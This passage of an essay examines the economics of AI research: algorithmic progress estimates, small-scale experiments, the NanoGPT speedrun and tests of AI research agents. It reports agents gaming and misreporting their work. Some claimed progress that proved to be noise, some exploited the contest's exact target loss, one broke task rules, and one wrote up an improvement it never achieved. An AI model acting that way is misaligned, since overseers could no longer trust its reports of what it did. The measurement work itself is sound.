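The total gain at small scale came to less than a factor of 100, even after adding published estimates for changes the experiments didn't cover, such as better data. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

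To look for the missing gains, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The value of s was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer without the newer components had an s of 0.089, which they treat as practically no difference. (Over six orders of magnitude of compute, though, even that gap would nearly double the newer version's advantage.)

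The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake. In an influential 2020 study, Kaplan and others advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the 2020 study's use of small models. The two rules perform about equally well at around 10^20 operations, but above that, the 2020 rule does increasingly worse than the Chinchilla rule.

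Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 models and get a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. Measured in doublings, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain.

Past estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. If developers keep training larger Transformers and invent nothing, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs still rises every year. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. Using an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but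 would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates for OpenAI, the slower rate lowers the returns to research, r, from about 1.4 to about 0.8.

The totals are uncertain because the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude or more. Epoch AI points out that the scaling experiments for LSTMs stop at about 10^17 operations. If the difference between the two values of s were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 operations held at its measured value. The conference version of the paper puts the total at 6,930. The share that depends on scale is more stable, at close to 90% in both versions. But LSTMs have had much less tuning at large scale than Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

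It's also unclear what researchers would have found if compute had stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found methods that suited it.

### How large past experiments were

An improvement that is most valuable at large scale can still be easy to discover at small scale. Barnett estimated the compute behind the 36 pretraining innovations in his catalogue and found that many came from modest experiments. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have developed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, mostly because they do the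 same mathematics more efficiently and so need no full training run to confirm that they work.

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea. These figures therefore leave out failed attempts and most of the later tests in which other researchers checked the idea at larger scale. This makes the catalogue better evidence of how much compute it takes to find an idea than of how much it takes to establish that the idea belongs in a frontier model.

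Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The essay is based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which divides innovations into compute-independent ones, useful at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring little or no benefit at small scale. In tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three compute-independent innovations together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

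Critics replied that the essay confuses the scale at which an improvement helps with the scale at which researchers can find it. The Transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each word) all started in experiments of around 10^19 operations, about one ten-millionth as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is also on the order of 10^19.

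The critics also objected that the team had tested only one compute-dependent innovation, multi-query attention. It didn't reduce loss in the small model, but its purpose is to save memory when a model generates text. The team didn't measure that saving, which engineers can calculate for a large model with simple arithmetic.

I think the critics are right about these examples, but the examples may not be typical. Very large advances are the easiest to notice in a small test, and the improvements AI companies now keep secret may transfer less predictably. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal compute-dependent gains. Josephson and the critics therefore agree that a useful experiment can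 be much smaller than a frontier run, but they disagree about how much smaller.

Running larger tests also takes less skill. Forethought observes that if nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

### When small tests rank ideas correctly

Developers already use small runs to forecast large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But it warns that small runs alone can't show whether such a forecast will hold, so someone has to check it at larger scale.

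Choosing between two methods takes more precision than forecasting the loss of one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that s, the exponent relating loss to compute, can be as low as 0.05 for language models. A 2% difference in loss then corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. The choice of hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, can easily cause errors of that size.

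Comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on their settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which their inventors had described as twice as fast. Tuning the learning rate in a commonly used recipe doubled AdamW's own speed on a small model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast, so small tests exaggerated their value.

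Qiu and colleagues found no such decline when they used rules they had derived for adjusting the settings of three of the newer optimizers as models grow. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished with incorrect rules. A method's advantage can therefore seem to depend on scale only because researchers scaled its settings badly. The LSTM comparison may have the same problem.

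The best-known set of such rules, µP, lets researchers tune a narrow model and reuse the settings, suitably rescaled, on a wider one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts that µP's inventors tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a 27% speed-up from settings tuned at 50 million parameters and carried over to a run with 420 times the compute.

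µP doesn't guarantee that the best architecture, batch size or training length for a small model will also be best for a large one. In tests on image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that µP worked well across widths but not for a much deeper model.

Small tests of training data can go wrong in a similar way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 data recipes with a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with one from carefully tuned billion-parameter models. At a standard learning rate, the two rankings matched poorly. When the researchers lowered the small model's learning rate at least thirtyfold, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. This change required no extra runs, although a billion parameters is still far from the frontier.

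For changes to the model itself, Lourie and colleagues found that small tests need many runs to be reliable. Small models are very sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. The researchers couldn't fit a scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each model size. A law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256.

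Testing one idea at four model sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters, with 256 settings per size, takes 1,024 runs and about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. With the compute for that one large run, a team could test three ideas in more than 3,000 small runs.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of whether normalisation should come before or after the main computation in each layer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their 1,535 small runs together used about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters, and led them to the answer the field had accepted, that it should come before. But the extrapolated curves alone didn't settle the question, because if the two designs could have different irreducible losses, normalising afterwards appeared to win eventually at larger scales. The researchers gave more weight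 to the sizes they had tested and to how hard each design was to tune, a judgement that is easier to make when the right answer is already known.

### Improvements that need no new large model

Researchers can test some ideas on a large model without training one from scratch. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner, starts from a model the company already has, as do inference techniques such as generating several answers and choosing the best. The gains from these methods can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run.

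These post-training experiments need little compute because they reuse a large model, and small models may be poor substitutes. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Forethought explains that a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and that small models' performance tends to level off much lower than that of large ones. Nobody has measured precisely how the benefit changes with compute. Barnett adds that post-training experiments may not continue to need so little compute as developers spend more on this kind of training.

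### How a shortage of large tests limits returns

Suppose a developer adopts a change only after confirming it in a near-frontier experiment, and can run only 20 of these a year. If one candidate in five passes, it adopts four changes a year. Running ten times as many small experiments might improve the candidates enough for two in five to pass, which would double the number of adopted changes to eight. But the developer could not adopt more than 20 changes a year, however many small experiments it ran.

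The limit of 20 confirmations depends on experiment compute relative to the largest training run, as in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model. If experiment compute triples in a year while the largest run grows fivefold, the developer can run only 12 confirmations, even though it could run three times as many small experiments. To keep running 20, its researchers would have to learn to rely on confirmations 40% smaller relative to the largest run.

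Barnett's catalogue gives some reason to hope that small experiments could stand in for large ones. If the total operations needed for each confirmation grew only about 2.5-fold a year, as the compute requirements he measured did, the developer could run about 24 confirmations instead of 12. However, the catalogue mostly records the experiments that introduced ideas, and the compute used in the large-scale tests that confirmed them may have grown much faster.

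## Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that avoids the problem of scale, because the small model that contestants experiment on is also the one they are judged on. They try to train a language model as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, about the level of the smallest version of GPT-2. They can change the model's design, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code. In May 2024 the training took about 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records later, it took under a minute and a half.

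Each record comes with its code, a description and timing logs, so anyone can see what changed and how much it helped. Because machines differ slightly in speed, contestants run both the current record and their new version on their own machine, and the maintainer subtracts the difference between the two times from the official time. The speedrun lists only successes, whereas Fishtest, the public testing system for Stockfish, also logs failed tests. But the speedrun is about training language models, and researchers can ask the contestants how long they worked.

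METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which made training 31 times as fast, by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. The first 20 records, up to January 2025, mostly brought an old training script up to date. Only one of them, the optimizer Muon, was an invention. It cut training time by 21%, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. A third of the records after the first 20 were inventions.

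The gains came partly from using the chips better and partly from better learning. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down a period of rapid progress in 2025, after the record had been stuck near three minutes. It roughly estimates that machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds and engineering saved about 9.

### What a 1% speedup costs people

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of how much human work the records had taken. The estimate focused on records set since January 2025, by which time contestants had mostly run out of existing techniques to import. Two contributors, who together held 25 of the 82 records, reported how many hours they had spent on six of their records.

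| Record | Cut in training time | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion for every record and estimate how many hours each took. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records in the table they were 37% too low overall. For instance, it estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change. After correcting for this, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

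The true effort per record could easily be higher. The table leaves out another 500 hours or so that one contributor reported spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers gave contestants their ideas.

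According to METR, a 1% speedup took about as much work when the record stood at three minutes as when it stood at a minute and a half. This is more surprising than the amount of work itself. Training speed, which corresponds to A here, doubled over that range. METR uses the research production function with λ set to 1, in which that doubling should multiply the work needed for each 1% by 2^β. If the work stayed the same, β is about 0, which taken literally would make r enormous.

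METR doubts that the hours of work needed per 1% gain would stay flat over a wider range, and there is reason to agree, because a single doubling is a short range over which to measure β. If β were 0.48, as in the Stockfish record, the hours per 1% would have risen by only about 40%. That increase would be hard to notice among records that took anywhere from 4 to 53 hours per 1%, or in an AI model's guesses about how long other people worked.

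The cost of a 1% speedup did rise over the whole contest. Before record 19, it was about $200 of the contestants' time, less than a tenth of the later figure. METR attributes the lower early cost to borrowing, since other people had already done most of the research behind those records. By the AI model's estimates, inventing a change takes about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as importing one. So the cost jumped when ready-made ideas ran low, then levelled off, and nobody knows how long it would stay level.

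According to the two contributors, their tools and intuitions improved with practice while the remaining ideas got scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, ideas were getting harder to find all along, and the cost stays flat only if contestants keep improving.

### Ideas as the bottleneck

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once an idea looked right, carrying it out was usually quick. One contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding the clue that led to record 34, then needed only a few hours of tuning. The inventor of record 58 tried about 30 ideas in three days over a Christmas break. Most failed, but one, a new form of attention, cut training time by 3.1%.

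These contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all of their records, some of it paid for by a sponsor, and did most of their testing on a single chip. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributor with 18 records spent about $170 on compute per record, compared with around $3,600 of labour at METR's wage.

The remark makes sense for a contest in which a full training run takes less than two minutes. Experiments at AI companies are far more expensive, and compute probably takes up most of the research budget, so a shortage of ideas in the speedrun doesn't imply a shortage at those companies. But the speedrun does show what happens when experiments become cheap. Contestants could have afforded many more runs, and the people who knew the contest best didn't think these would have helped much.

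### What AI agents achieved for $10,000

METR then tested whether AI agents (models that work through a task on their own and run code) could supply the missing ideas. It ran six models, each starting from record 78 (85.56 seconds). Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to four machines like those used in the contest, with 32 chips in all. METR's software prompted the agents to keep going because they often declared themselves finished before trying very hard.

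Experiments accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so an agent that used its whole budget would have spent at least $7,000 on them. That is about twice what either human contributor had spent on compute for all of their records. METR thinks much of this spending was wasted.

Training times and final losses vary from run to run, so an agent's best score is partly luck. METR therefore took every solution reported as progress, along with the three best from every $500 of spending, and re-ran each at least 40 times. The re-runs showed that all the progress GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported was noise.

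The other four models made real gains. For the newer ones, each doubling of spending, up to several thousand dollars, added roughly the same gain. A best-of-n search produces this logarithmic pattern when quality has an exponential tail. The final gains were small, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, which is as much as one or two typical human records added.

METR defines an expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The horizon was zero for the two models whose apparent improvements were only noise, and between $600 and $3,300 for the rest. Opus 4.8 had the highest, equivalent to about 22 hours of human work, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

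These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% speedup, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to $120, and if they need $10,000, it grows to $14,400. The money wasted on experiments matters much less, because the agent was limited by how little it found. If Opus 4.8 had found the same 1.5% speedup for almost nothing, people would have needed about $3,750 to match it, so its horizon would have grown by only a few hundred dollars.

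GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training code, most of them different combinations of a few settings, such as how long to continue training after the planned schedule ends. It made more than 20 times as many attempts as the human behind record 58, who tried about 30 ideas, but achieved about a third of the gain. This comparison slightly favors the human, because METR picked a record that had succeeded and a variant is a smaller change than an idea. Even so, ranking the two efforts by number of experiments would wrongly put GPT-5.5 first.

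METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the two best models' changes were good enough to adopt. The maintainer approved roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own logs. People often contribute this kind of improvement. The maintainer also approved of a change by Opus 4.8 that gave a larger share of training to the final stage, when the model being trained sees longer passages. With this change, training reached the target about 60 steps sooner.

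One rejected change trained until the loss first touched the target and then stopped. Another stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both save time by exploiting the contest's exact target loss. The maintainer said the agents' changes in general were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

Prior knowledge probably didn't inflate the gains. In earlier runs that started from record 12, METR found models reusing improvements they had seen in training, and it discarded those results. The models showed no knowledge of the records after number 78. On the other hand, record 78 already contained some changes found by AI agents, which left less for new agents to find.

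### The apple-picking model

If an agent can beat a human with a budget of $1,000, it seems that a developer could run it ten times and beat a human with $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

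h · e^(−a·X − p·Y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·Y)

where h is the share within the agent's reach, X and Y are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

The following numbers are made up to resemble METR's results for Opus 4.8. The apples stand for training time that could be eliminated. People remove 1% of what is left for every $2,500 spent. The agent can reach only 1.5% of the total, but it finds that portion quickly.

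| Spending | Cut by people alone | Cut by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | 3.9% | 1.5% |

A second agent run costing $3,300 would add only about 0.2%, because the first has already found most of the easy improvements. Spending another $3,300 on people would add another 1.3%. The developer should stop the agent well before it stalls, once the next dollar would gain more if spent on a person, which in this example is after about $1,400.

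In the research production function, a single number, A, determines how hard the next improvement is. In this model, the difficulty also depends on who made the earlier improvements. An agent can find many improvements to one training script and none to another that is equally fast. A measured return to agent experiments therefore applies only to the script on which it was measured.

A better agent therefore produces a jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. A new model finds a further set of improvements that earlier models could not, and progress then returns to the pace that people can sustain. If companies release new models often enough, the jumps could look like smooth progress.

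Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several things that could change its results. People's discoveries may bring new improvements within the agents' reach, and agents help people work faster as well as working alone. The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, and ignores the limited supply of compute for experiments. It fits METR's runs only loosely. It predicts that gains level off completely, but the newer AI models kept gaining a little with each doubling of their budget, at least into the thousands of dollars.

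### Newer models on a different track

The speedrun also has a track on which contestants may change only the optimizer, its settings and a few related choices. They try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, regardless of how long training takes. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, has used this track to test agents on a larger scale than METR did.

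In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry at the time. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on its starting point.

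Three months later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models over 153 runs, this time without internet access. The agents started from a basic recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table shows the best result for some of the models.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
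| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 did much better than the models that METR had tested. The ranking barely changed when Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments, so Fable 5's advantage didn't come mainly from running more of them. Almost all the models had similar ideas. The weaker ones dropped an idea after a single unlucky run, or blamed it for a bug in their own code. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests, retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together.

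Even Fable 5 had sharply diminishing returns. It saved 280 steps on the first day, then took nearly eight more days to save another 284. Luck also affected the results, since two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart.

An agent that closes 82% of this gap is mostly finding improvements that people have already made, which is easier than improving on the current record, as METR's agents had to. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In the apple-picking model, newer agents reach much higher, but this test doesn't show whether they can reach apples that people haven't.

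### Whether the records have sped up

If cheap agents and more experiments were speeding up this kind of research, records should fall faster. In August 2026, METR looked for such a change around January 2026 in seven long series of algorithmic improvements, including Stockfish's rating. Only two series contained records credited to AI. These were the NanoGPT speedrun and a contest to train an image classifier on one chip to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Neither showed a clear change in slope.

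AI's direct contribution to the speedrun was small. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person by April, and a fifth did by August. The first four together cut training time by about 4%, and one of their agents found that the training code had been ignoring a setting for months. A system from Recursive, a company that automates AI research, also cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. In the CIFAR-10 contest, an automated system from Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, a large step but not an unusual one in that contest's history.

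METR calls the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, because many groups had announced successes with AI-driven optimisation. The NanoGPT series is also hard to interpret, because progress was slow for most of 2025 but has been steady since September 2025, and some of the later contestants may have used AI without saying so. AI companies could be finding improvements faster and keeping them secret.

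Two records in the autumn of 2026 cut the training time much more than the other records since January 2025. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record in that period. Before that autumn, the time had fallen to 67.6 seconds in steps of 8% or less. A package of changes, including a large table of short word sequences and a new optimizer, then cut it to 39.9 seconds. In October, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds.

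Brunborg observed that web text is full of phrases and quotations that recur, but too rarely for a small model to learn them. He used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a lookup table of which words tend to follow a given sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick*, the Book of Revelation, and other texts, the hints reduce its loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2.

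This one idea made training six times as fast. The roughly 75 earlier records, dating back to January 2025, had together made training 5.4 times as fast. At METR's rate of 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, a sixfold speedup should take about 2,800 hours, more than the 1,650 hours METR estimated for all work on the contest up to April 2026.

METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress was regular, but the cost per 1% was steady only because nobody made a discovery this large during the period METR covered. If the value of ideas has a fat tail, as at Bing, long stretches of small gains are normal, and an average over one of them will understate what the search eventually yields. The jump also doesn't show that more experiments would have produced it sooner, because it came from noticing a resource that contestants had left unused through dozens of records.

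The hints may help a large model less, since a network with a thousand times as many parameters can memorise far more of those phrases by itself. Muon's value outside the contest became clear only when other developers tried it on models thousands of times larger.

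## Evidence from automated search and AI research agents

People chose most of the experiments behind the speedrun's records. In automated search, a program chooses them, so a developer can run many more experiments without hiring anyone. The earliest programs followed simple rules, while the newest use language models to propose ideas, write the code and interpret the results.

### Random search as a rival

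The simplest form of automated search picks hyperparameters at random. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that this usually beats trying every combination on a regular grid, because only a few hyperparameters matter much and nobody knows in advance which ones. With two hyperparameters, nine runs on a grid try only three values of each, while nine random runs try nine. Random search needs far more trials to find excellent combinations than good ones. Sixty trials have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, but it takes about 600 to have the same chance of including one of the best 0.5%.

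Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) had one neural network generate designs for image classifiers and learn from the results. They trained 12,800 designs, up to 800 at a time. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 0.09 percentage points less than a similar human-designed network.

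In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much neural architecture search gains from choosing candidate designs cleverly rather than at random. A random search that stopped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both an image benchmark and a language benchmark. Researchers had probably limited the search to designs that mostly work, which left the search method little to add.

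If the winning score depends on how many trials a team ran, the score means little without that number. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of trials n, up to the number they ran:

expected best of n = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Here V is the score of one random trial, the sum runs over the team's observed scores v, and each probability is a share of the team's trials. If four trials score 70, 72, 74 and 80, the formula gives 74 for one trial, 76 for two and 78 for four. In one of their comparisons, a simple statistical method scored higher than a neural network with up to 10 trials and lower with more.

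The formula assumes independent trials, but an AI agent learns from each result before it chooses the next experiment. Researchers who want to measure how an agent's results improve with more experiments therefore have to run the whole search several times. Few can afford to, and most published results for agents come from one or a handful of runs.

### What counts as a discovery

ASI-Arch, a 2025 system, uses language models to invent forms of linear attention, in which compute grows in proportion to the length of a text instead of its square. The models propose a design, write the code, train the network, analyse the result and repeat. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which introduced the system, reported that 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) produced 106 designs better than the state of the art. The number of discoveries rose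 in proportion to compute, which the paper presented as a scaling law for scientific discovery. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) gives the number of such designs as 105 and reports no sign of saturation.

A design counts as a discovery if it beats a fixed set of human-made designs, even if it doesn't beat ASI-Arch's own earlier discoveries. About one experiment in 17 led to a discovery. Any search with a constant success rate will make discoveries in proportion to compute, even if it picks designs at random and learns nothing. Growth in proportion to compute would be remarkable if each discovery improved on the last.

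The table shows what a purely random search with ASI-Arch's success rate would produce, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution.

| Experiments | Designs that beat the fixed bar | Designs that beat all earlier ones | Best design (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 7.5 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 592 | 9.8 | 3.85 |

The first count never levels off, while improvement in the best design becomes very slow. ASI-Arch builds on its earlier results, so its best design may well have improved faster than this, but we can't tell from a count of discoveries whether it did.

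Rules that the system distilled from the designs also carried over from one family of linear attention to three others. But the designs had not yet been optimized to run efficiently, and a design that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps saves no compute if each step takes much longer.

Later systems have put more effort into choosing ideas. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a search that starts with about 150 entries of prior knowledge from 100 papers. The search retrains promising designs at about 340 million parameters on a billion tokens (pieces of text), and checks that no design has access to the words it is supposed to predict. Each retraining takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, a twentieth of what the experiments in the original Transformer paper used, so even the verified designs were tested far below frontier scale.

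*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes an October 2026 system of 16 AI researchers, all running on GPT-6 Astra, with a limit of only 80 rounds of research. Up to eight researchers work at once. They run experiments in parallel but propose ideas one at a time, so that no two propose the same thing. This avoids some of the overlap that lowers λ but adds some waiting time. After each researcher has had one turn, a selection rule decides which goes next, balancing past success against the chance that a less-tried researcher would do better.

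### Loops that keep what works

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler loop. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, keeps the edit if the model improves, and then tries something else. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

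One in every 35 experiments produced an improvement, worth about 0.6% on average, and these gains stacked. Karpathy said he hadn't found these changes in his own manual tuning.

For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. It produced new network features as well as adjusted settings, and training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65, a further 8%. The second round was nearly as productive as the first, but it drew on a contest into which people had put an estimated 1,650 hours of work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would have done with another few hundred experiments and no new source of ideas.

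The number of changes a loop keeps is a poor measure of progress because some changes look like improvements only by chance. Garry's List, an online publication, describes an autoresearch run on eight H100s that had kept 29 changes after 276 experiments. If one useless change in 20 passes by chance, 276 experiments produce about 14 false improvements. Retesting the kept changes on a larger model, as Karpathy did with his 20, removes many of these.

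AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs instead of only the best one. Language models propose edits to the more successful programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. One of its discoveries made a piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall gain was smaller because that code accounts for only a small part of a training run.

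DeepMind's figures also show that better proposals can greatly reduce the number of samples a search needs. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands, partly because it used stronger models and gave them more context. DeepMind also tested weakened versions of AlphaEvolve on two kinds of mathematical problem. The versions that used only a small language model, or that didn't build on earlier successes, ended with worse scores than the full system for the same compute.

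*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) applied evolutionary search to AI training. Within ten rounds, the search cut the training time of a NanoGPT script from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The script was much slower than the speedrun record of the time, so many known improvements were still available, but the searches tended to level off early and only some kept improving with more rounds. The researchers also trained the language model on the results of its own ideas. Its average idea got better but its best ones didn't, because it settled on simple changes that reliably helped a little. This kind of improvement doesn't help a developer that wants rare large gains.

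An agent with a far larger compute budget improved on the work of specialists. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave it 11,000 H100-hours to find the best training data mixture for a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. Staff had settled on the earlier mixture after more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments and comparisons with other datasets. The agent used about a twentieth as much compute, but it started from their result and could read their findings. It reran experiments to challenge some of those findings and discovered flaws in the benchmarks.

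### Epoch AI's test of invention

All these agents started with a method they could adjust. In October 2026, Epoch AI published InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent with plenty of compute can come up with a new method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and instructed them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access. Epoch AI compared each agent's gain over that baseline with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

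On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it already had access to. But its technique made training much slower. After adjusting for training time and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

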